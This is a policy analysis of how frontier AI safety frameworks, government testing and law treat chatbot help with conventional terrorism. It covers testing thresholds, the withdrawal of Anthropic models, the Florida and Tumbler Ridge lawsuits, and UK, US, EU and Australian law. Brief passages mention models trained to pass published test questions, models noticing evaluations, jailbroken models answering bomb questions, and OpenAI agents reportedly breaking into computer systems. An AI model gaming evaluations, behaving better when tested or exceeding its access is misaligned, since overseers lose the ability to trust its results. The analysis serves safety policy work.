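Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns new agents with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes testing, in partnership with governments and private firms, how much the company's models help with high-yield explosives. Anthropic's usage policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), bans help with making them. However, no result of the explosives tests automatically triggers stronger safeguards under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

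Anthropic's best testing tools also concentrate on biology. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system, completed in October, for finding ways past safeguards. Anthropic judged the system against hundreds of outside testers who had spent months attacking the company's biological weapons filters. The same kind of system could presumably attack an explosives filter.

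OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm. OpenAI builds its CBRN safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The framework's middle tier covers models that give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. This fixed baseline is sensible because a dangerous model could appear to add nothing if testers compared it with the latest search engines, which increasingly contain AI.

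OpenAI leaves out conventional attacks, probably because they are familiar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A large bombing could meet every condition except novelty.

Meta's test excludes most conventional attacks for a similar reason. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Meta's framework, under which the company stops development if a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe, and withholds release if the model would give significant help without uniquely enabling one. People have bombed buildings for more than a century without AI, so a model would not uniquely enable that kind of attack. The institute also found that Google DeepMind gave few details of how it chooses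 its thresholds.

xAI took a different approach and set numerical limits on how its models answer biological and chemical questions. Such a limit measures willingness to help rather than ability. It is a weak protection against a model that somebody could alter, but it would suit conventional terrorism better than a capability threshold does, because nearly every good model already knows a lot about the subject.

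### Government testing in the United States and Britain

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", so a model that was excellent at designing bombs but poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

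The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. In November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that officials would not disclose details, so outsiders cannot check how the scheme works in practice.

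The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may have a wider remit. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, and CAISI has renegotiated them. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

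NIST describes these tests broadly as covering capabilities and risks that affect national security, which could include explosives and attack planning. Hadley understands the agreements to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and sees no plan to systematically measure how models respond to would-be terrorists.

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, which is the right way to find out what a model can do. For conventional attacks, what the finished product will do for an ordinary customer matters more, so CAISI would have to test that version too.

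Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of open models and safeguards against biological misuse. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) notes that the institute also lists criminal misuse among its subjects but does not name terrorism. The institute could therefore add terrorism without much change to its remit. But like CAISI, it depends largely on developers' cooperation for access to models before release.

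### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the US Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The result is a de facto licensing system, although the order promised no licensing.

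The withdrawal shows that a government can remove a closed model from every customer within days if it has legal power over the developer. A government could not do the same with Kimi K3 once people had downloaded the weights. The case does not show that withdrawal would stop terrorists, who could move to another chatbot, and every legitimate user lost the models for 19 days. Heath knows of no government that has restricted an AI model this way because of terrorism.

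The power to withdraw a model would be more useful as a credible last resort when a developer refuses to fix a serious failure. For that to work, the government would have to publish its standard for withdrawal in advance, at least in outline, so that developers know what to fix.

### What the European, Californian and New York rules require

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them a way to comply. The code calls for a framework in which a developer identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, and METR (2025) drew up an example. The code specifies four risks: CBRN, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer could add conventional terrorism, but the code doesn't single it out. This omission matters because,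 of the bodies Heath compared, only the EU's AI Office can compel access to a model and threaten its developer with large fines.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports. Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and summaries of their assessments before releasing powerful new models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, notes that developers face financial penalties for breaking commitments in their own frameworks.

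According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The second condition excludes conventional terrorism even when an attack meets the first. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, more than three times the threshold. Even if a chatbot had helped to design the truck bomb, the attack would have fallen outside the definition because the weapon was conventional and people carried out the attack. The grid attack in the GAO's tests would probably fall outside it too, even if it caused billions of dollars in damage.

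New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In the version the governor agreed to in December 2025, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the law's duties begin on 1 January 2027. The act's definition of serious harm resembles California's, so it leaves the same gap. State rules may not last. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

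### Whether conventional terrorism falls between the schemes

Hadley and Heath both argue that existing schemes neglect terrorism because they treat it as part of some other danger. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, makes a similar complaint about developers in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 commentary in Breaking Defense. Hadley's organisation runs a terrorism benchmark and Heath founded a company that works on red teaming (testing by simulated attackers), so both could benefit if others adopted their proposals. But the rules largely support their argument.

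| Scheme | Main dangers | Power over developers | Conventional terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Hacking | Voluntary | Not covered |
| CAISI agreements | National security risks | Voluntary | Not named |
| UK AISI | Biological misuse, hacking, criminal misuse | Largely voluntary | Not named, but could fit criminal misuse |
| EU code | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Access and fines under the AI Act | Not named |
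| California | CBRN help and autonomous crimes, above a size limit | Penalties | Outside the definition |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | Penalties | Outside the definition |

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a bill in Congress, would require annual assessments of the threat for six years, but Heath points out that it would not require developers to test or fix anything.

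Some AI companies do test for terrorist misuse. Besides its explosives tests, Anthropic has outside experts probe subjects in its usage policy, according to its *Voluntary commitments*, and OpenAI tests for extremism as a category of prohibited content. But companies have published promises about what they will do if a model fails a biological test, and there is no equivalent for extremism tests. When a model fails one of those, the public usually learns neither the pass mark nor what the company did next.

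Brobst's strongest argument is that incompetence and bad logistics ruin many attacks, and that AI can help attackers overcome both. To show what is at stake, Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which by the commentary's count killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing. The comparison overstates the importance of information, because the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and gathered thousands of pounds of material, neither of which a chatbot could have given them.

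Brobst wants developers to treat conventional threats about as seriously as CBRN threats, and to work with intelligence agencies to find terrorists' accounts even when individual conversations break no rules. Working with agencies this way is reasonable if they already have a suspect, but a general search would be intrusive. A more useful proposal is to strengthen safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. Militants who capture a heavy machine gun need this help and few civilians do, though museums and mine-clearance teams would need exemptions.

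### The case for concentrating on mass-casualty weapons

The best argument for the present focus is that a single biological attack could kill more people than decades of bombings. Developers and governments also have few specialists who can safely test models for this risk. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it leaves other harms to its usage policy. If it added terrorism to the first policy, campaigners could fairly ask it to add fraud and child abuse too.

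A capability threshold would also work badly for conventional attacks. Most capable models can already explain crowd movements, translate a manual or help someone plan a journey, so they would all exceed a low threshold, and developers would have to withhold them or ignore their own rule. A high threshold, such as the ability to invent a new kind of explosive, would miss nearly everything that attackers ask for.

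These are good reasons not to copy the CBRN rules, but weaker reasons to have no terrorism category at all. A developer can test whether its finished product helps would-be attackers without deciding that the underlying model is too dangerous to exist. Text-based tests are also much cheaper than an eight-week laboratory trial. The expected-harm comparison cannot settle the priority either, because it depends on probabilities nobody can measure.

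### What a terrorism category would measure

Hadley wants testers to score willingness and uplift separately because they call for different fixes. A model that agrees to help but gives useless instructions needs better refusal training before its knowledge improves, while an output filter is more urgent for one that usually refuses but occasionally gives excellent instructions. The tests should cover planning, weapons, security advice, recruitment and fundraising, in several languages and over long conversations. They should also include harmless requests, since otherwise a developer could pass with a model that refuses to discuss history.

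Each subject needs its own pass mark, because a good average across subjects can hide a dangerous weakness in one of them. Suppose a developer promises that its product will give usable help in fewer than 1 percent of explosives requests. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the product would have only about a 5 percent chance of handling 300 independent requests without a failure. Testers would therefore need about 300 results without a failure to support the promise with reasonable confidence, and another 300 for each other subject. Software can grade most of the responses, but explosives specialists should check a sample.

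The developer should also say before testing what it will do if the model fails. For explosives, it could delay release until a filter brings the rate down. For advice about public events, where refusals would annoy many innocent users, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts would be more proportionate. California can penalise developers for breaking commitments in their published frameworks, which could make a commitment on terrorism more credible but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave it out.

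### Who would run the tests

Heath proposes regular red teaming, a shared channel for intelligence about terrorist misuse, and permanent staff working on the problem at bodies such as CAISI, AISI and the EU's AI Office. Earlier academic tests, including one in 2024 with 2,250 requests across five platforms, found frequent failures but were not repeated as models changed. Permanent funding would let the same body test each new generation of models.

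The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the shared database of hashes of terrorist content, could host part of the work. GIFCT (2025) describes a working group that developed common practices for AI safety tools against terrorist exploitation. The forum knows the companies well, and nearly all the leading developers or their parent companies are members, so it is a good place to exchange warnings but a poor judge of who passes the tests. CAISI or AISI would be better placed to decide that, with terrorism specialists writing the test questions.

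Government involvement would also keep the test questions realistic. An article in War on the Rocks argues for better ways to share threat intelligence with frontier AI developers. An agency that learns how a terrorist group is using chatbots could turn the method into a test question without revealing its source.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

Publishing successful prompts would show plotters how to get help. Even a detailed ranking is risky, because plotters could use it to choose which chatbot to try first for a given task. But if testers publish nothing, customers and legislators can't compare products, and a careless company avoids embarrassment. A reasonable compromise is to tell the developer everything immediately, allow a fixed period for repairs, and then publish scores for broad subjects without the questions or answers.

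Outside reviewers could check the parts of risk reports that the public cannot see. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic discloses where it has redacted its risk reports and tries to briefly explain each redaction. It must obtain an external review when a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one. A terrorism category would need outside review from the start, because reports on it would normally keep details secret.

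Developers might also train their models on the test. A model can learn to refuse the test questions while still answering other dangerous ones. Testers can guard against this by keeping most questions secret, replacing them often, and comparing results on published and secret questions. If a model refuses 95 percent of the published questions but only 70 percent of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it to refuse the published questions rather than dangerous requests in general.

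Keeping test questions secret does not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. In a different context, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models notice evaluations more often than the company believes. Testers should therefore compare their scores with the failures a company's reviewers find in real conversations, and treat a large difference as a reason to repeat the test.

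## Criminal offences, liability and online safety law

Tests before release are meant to stop a model from helping a plotter. Criminal law and lawsuits mostly apply later, once someone has asked for the help or used it, although the prospect of prison or damages can change behaviour in advance. The law is clearest about the user, who has the intent. It is much less settled for the company behind the chatbot, and it rarely reaches someone who alters an open-weight model and uploads it.

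### Offences by users

British law punishes terrorists' preparations at a very early stage. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers any preparatory act by someone who intends to commit terrorism or help another person commit it, and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Hall (2025) concludes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that using generative AI with that intent is enough to commit the offence. Because the offence depends on what the user does, a question could still be evidence against them even if the chatbot refuses to answer it.

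Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, possess or view information that by its nature gives practical help to a terrorist, even if the person has no plan to use it. Hall thinks a chatbot's advice on carrying out an attack would qualify. Journalists, academics and others with a reasonable excuse have a defence, but a teenager who was only curious might not. Courts may have to decide whether the offence covers a bomb recipe that is confidently worded but wrong, since it would help nobody.

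Receiving terrorist training is also an offence, but Hall doubts that the offence covers people who teach themselves with an ordinary chatbot, because no person has trained them. This gap matters little because the preparation and possession offences would usually apply. It does not protect human trainers, such as those who taught ISWAP's commanders.

AI-made propaganda falls under the same rules as any other propaganda. Hall (2026) reports in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that the number of British terrorism prosecutions in 2024 was among the highest on record, and that documentary offences, such as encouraging terrorism, dominated them. So most British cases involving AI output will probably concern posts and files rather than bombs.

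Hall finds no terrorism offence when a chatbot gradually radicalises a user in a private conversation, unless the user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions. He calls this the hardest legal problem in the field, though he knew of no chatbot designed for the purpose. His term as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation ended in November 2026, and Rupert Jones succeeded him. *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website* invites evidence for a government-commissioned review of the encouragement offence, which would be a natural place to consider such conversations.

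American law is narrower and has no general offence of possessing attack instructions, partly because the First Amendment protects most speech and reading. Prosecutors rely heavily on two laws against material support, a term that includes money, training, expert advice and services. One covers people who know or intend that their support will be used in a terrorist crime, and the other covers people who knowingly support a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist.

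A supporter who used a chatbot to translate propaganda under Islamic State's direction would be providing the group with a service. Someone who made similar propaganda independently would not, because the Supreme Court distinguished coordinated support from independent advocacy in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A lone attacker with no link to a designated group is not supporting one, so prosecutors would usually charge him with weapons offences or attempted murder.

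These laws could in principle apply to a chatbot company too. A company that kept serving an account after learning that it belonged to ISWAP, a designated organisation, would be knowingly providing a service, but it would commit no crime if it didn't know. The law therefore gives companies a strong reason to close terrorist accounts they have identified, but little reason to look for others.

### Altering or distributing a model for terrorists

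British offences already cover the worst cases. According to Hall, someone who adapts a model to help others carry out attacks is preparing terrorism. If the model is specially adapted to give attack instructions, the file could be illegal to possess under Section 58, even though a user must prompt it before it produces anything. Section 58 would apply most easily to a downloaded copy, because a customer of a hosted service doesn't possess the whole model.

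Most stripped models don't fit this description, because a model with its refusals removed will write a violent novel as readily as a bomb recipe, and the person who uploads it may have no interest in terrorism. The Serious Crime Act 2007 can apply to people who help with certain offences they believe someone will commit, but Hall describes it as complicated and rarely used, and wants Parliament to simplify it.

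He also suggests considering a "tool-type" offence modelled on Britain's law against hacking tools. It would punish making, adapting or supplying a program designed for a terrorist offence, even if nobody had used it. Prosecutors would not have to connect the developer to a particular attacker. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, took this approach to AI models optimised for making child abuse images. A terrorism offence is harder to define this way, because child abuse images are always illegal, while most of the chemistry in a bomb manual is legal.

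The main danger is that such an offence would cover too much. Hall points out that the developer of a general model with millions of users can be virtually certain that somebody will use it to produce terrorist content, and English law can treat virtual certainty as intention. He would therefore limit the offence to programs specifically designed for that purpose. He thinks even this narrower offence would be very difficult to prove for propaganda tools, and for those he prefers an offence covering programs designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality.

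A hatred offence could apply to a purpose-built neo-Nazi chatbot, but it would not cover an ordinary model with its safeguards removed. Parliament could cover more uploaders by punishing recklessness, but this would expose safety researchers to prosecution for sharing altered models for study. It seems better to prosecute people who advertise a model for attacks, or who keep supplying it after learning that a customer is a terrorist. There may be very few such people, so controls on repositories would probably do more about other uploaders.

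### The Florida cases

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, which killed two people. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". After reviewing the accused gunman's chat logs, his prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials since March 2024 on threats and on cooperation with police. These could show what the company knew about the danger.

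Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. The state's standard jury instructions also require a conscious intent that the crime take place. This is the hardest requirement to meet, and Uthmeier's announcement omits it. Nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee wanted the shooting to happen. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as denying any responsibility.

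In September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier proposed a law with criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Its effect would depend on how much fault it required. Punishing companies for ignoring known failures could improve safeguards, whereas punishing them for every harmful answer would encourage them to make their chatbots refuse any question about violence.

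The state also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alleging negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability (WGCU, *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the 83-page complaint draws largely on news articles and other public reports, so it may add little evidence about the shooting until the state obtains internal documents. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

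On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion relies partly on incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems, but these incidents have little to do with a gunman's questions. An injunction would also leave every other developer free to continue. By early December there were no reports of a ruling on the injunction or of criminal charges against OpenAI.

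### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Private claimants have also sued OpenAI, which by June faced more than 20 lawsuits over harms allegedly linked to ChatGPT, including one from the family of a Florida State victim, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The largest group of claims concerns the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province has since filed its own suit in California.

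OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province's decision to sue in California weakens that argument. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions, including for weapons guidance (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Four days later OpenAI moved to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

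### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech or a product

American courts will rarely punish a company for its chatbot's answers if they are protected speech, but the company may be liable for a defective design if the chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling comes from a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations on Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to give the chatbot's output First Amendment protection at that stage of the case, WUFT (2025) reports. Futurism quotes her as writing that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

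The judge also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in it. But this was one trial judge's early ruling, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court reviewed it.

Developers could still be liable even if a chatbot's answers count as speech. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a US federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that case, that it intended to help murderers, and no mainstream chatbot company would make a similar concession.

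Another possible defence is Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for information provided by others. Courts have not settled whether it covers a chatbot's answers, which it fits less well than a search engine's links because the company's own model generates them.

European claimants will be able to avoid much of this argument. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must still prove a defect and a causal link, though courts can presume either in some technically complex cases. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect most hobbyists who share altered models.

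### Foreseeability and the duty to warn

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and American law generally imposes no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. Therapists are an exception in California, whose Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that they may have to protect a patient's intended victim. OpenAI denies having a similar duty, and it has a reasonable argument, because it doesn't treat its users.

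The claimants can also argue, without relying on that exception, that the company's own product increased the danger, since everyone has a duty to take reasonable care over the risks they create. Much depends on what was said in the conversations. OpenAI's position is fairly strong if ChatGPT only failed to prevent the attack, but weaker if it encouraged violence or gave technical help.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI could cite these figures as evidence that its safeguards often worked, while claimants could argue that the refusals were repeated signs that something might be wrong. In the Florida State case, OpenAI identified the account only after the shooting, so claimants would have to show that it should have noticed the danger earlier.

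### Whether the answer caused the attack

Claimants normally have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. They must also show that the conduct and the harm are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible, which is difficult when another person deliberately commits a crime in between. Courts are more willing to find such a connection if that crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against.

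The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in the Florida dispute, Uthmeier compares ChatGPT to a human accomplice, while OpenAI says it only provided information already widely available online. OpenAI's argument is strong for facts the gunman could have looked up days before, but weaker for the practical question about his gun minutes before the shooting, when a refusal might at least have delayed him.

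In the Tumbler Ridge cases, a claim that OpenAI should have called the police depends on what the police would have done, while a claim about the chatbot's answers depends more on the full logs. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's account that the shooter disliked ChatGPT's newer, more cautious answers, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. If she got important help elsewhere, it would be harder to blame the attack on ChatGPT.

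### What *Twitter v. Taamneh* limits

Relatives of a man killed in Islamic State's 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American law that lets victims sue those who aid international terrorism. They argued that the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms and did too little to stop it. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and that running a service open to everyone and failing to remove terrorists was not enough.

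The court applied the same reasoning in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided drug cartels. General knowledge that some customers will commit crimes is therefore a weak basis for an aiding claim. This would protect a chatbot company in most cases, including one in which Boko Haram members used accounts the company had not identified.

A chatbot differs from the platforms in *Taamneh* because it writes a new answer to the attacker's question. That makes its help more specific, but a claimant must still show that somebody at the company knew enough to take part consciously. Evidence that staff recognised a plotter and let him continue would bring a case much closer to liability.

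The statute at issue in *Taamneh* covers only international terrorism linked to a designated organisation, so it doesn't apply directly to the Florida State or Tumbler Ridge shootings. But the Supreme Court drew on ordinary principles of aiding and abetting, which other judges can apply to the aiding claims against OpenAI. Since OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, it will be hard to argue that the company consciously joined her plan. Negligence looks like the better claim, because plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI was careless rather than that it was complicit.

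### British, European and Australian online safety law

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including terrorist content, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. It was designed for social networks and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, says the act covers chatbots that search several websites and AI-made material that users share on a platform. A chatbot that only answers a single user from its training may fall outside the act. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* quotes Hall's early criticism that the act is "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI".

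In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the illegal-content duties. This would give them a legal reason to block bomb-making instructions, which are illegal to possess. It would do much less to prevent radicalising conversations, because the act defines illegal content in terms of criminal offences, and a private conversation usually involves none. Hall also notes that the act puts duties on services rather than programmers, so somebody who only writes or alters a model has no duties under it.

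The EU's terrorist content regulation requires hosting services to remove material within one hour of an official order. It covers propaganda and attack instructions, but only if a service stores them for a user and makes them available to the public. The regulation therefore changes how quickly platforms remove AI-made propaganda. It does not cover what a chatbot tells a user in a private chat, such as a bomb recipe, unless someone posts it on a forum.

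Australia has gone further with an industry standard that, since December 2024, has required higher-risk generative AI services to reduce the risk that users will produce "pro-terror" material, which includes instructions for terrorist acts. The standard also places duties on platforms that distribute models, and companies that break it face civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In November 2024 the government promised a broader digital duty of care, which would require services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Australian approach suits chatbots best because it applies before anyone publishes the material.

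### The US Congress

The House of Representatives passed August Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in November 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security would carry out annual threat assessments under the bill. The bill could improve what the government knows, including about foreign models and models stripped of their safeguards. It has not become law and will lapse if it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

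Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism, asked the GAO for a separate review on 17 March 2026. In his letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), he asks how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorism, how it has changed the work of police and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies. These questions are more useful for policy than whether a chatbot will produce a plan. The GAO ran its covert tests in response to an earlier request from Senator Maggie Hassan, so they do not address Pfluger's questions.

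In April the same House committee let members question models with their safeguards removed. In *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), one congressman says the models answered questions about building a nuclear bomb. Some of the answers may have been wrong, but the demonstration could still have persuaded members that rules for hosted chatbots will not be enough.

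Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in 2027. Mascaro reports that one of Hassan's first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. A hearing imposes no duties on companies, but the committee could question them under oath about what they fixed after the GAO's tests and use the answers to draft a bill.

### Foreign and anonymous developers

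| Instrument | Behaviour it could change | Foreign company | Anonymous developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorism offences | Planning attacks; adapting a model for attackers | Some apply abroad, but Britain needs custody of a suspect | Only if police identify the person |
| Hall's tool-type offence | Making or supplying purpose-built terrorist models | Depends on its territorial scope and on arrest or extradition | Only if police identify the person |
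| US material support law | Knowingly serving a designated group | Sometimes, if the US has jurisdiction | Only if investigators identify the person |
| American civil suits | Design, monitoring and warnings | If a US court has jurisdiction and can enforce a judgment | Practically no |
| EU product liability | Safety of commercial software | Yes, often through an importer or representative | Practically no |
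| Online safety law | Safeguards and removal by services | Yes, if it serves local users | No, but duties can fall on the service that hosts the model |
| Assessment bill, GAO review and hearings | What Congress and agencies know | No duties | No duties |

Fines and damages can influence a foreign company that has local customers, staff or payments to lose. An anonymous uploader often has none of these. Hall acknowledges that the person responsible for a terrorist chatbot may be overseas or impossible to identify, but thinks an offence could still send technology companies a powerful signal that such chatbots should not be publicly available. That signal will matter only if the company hosting the model cares about the law of the country that created the offence.
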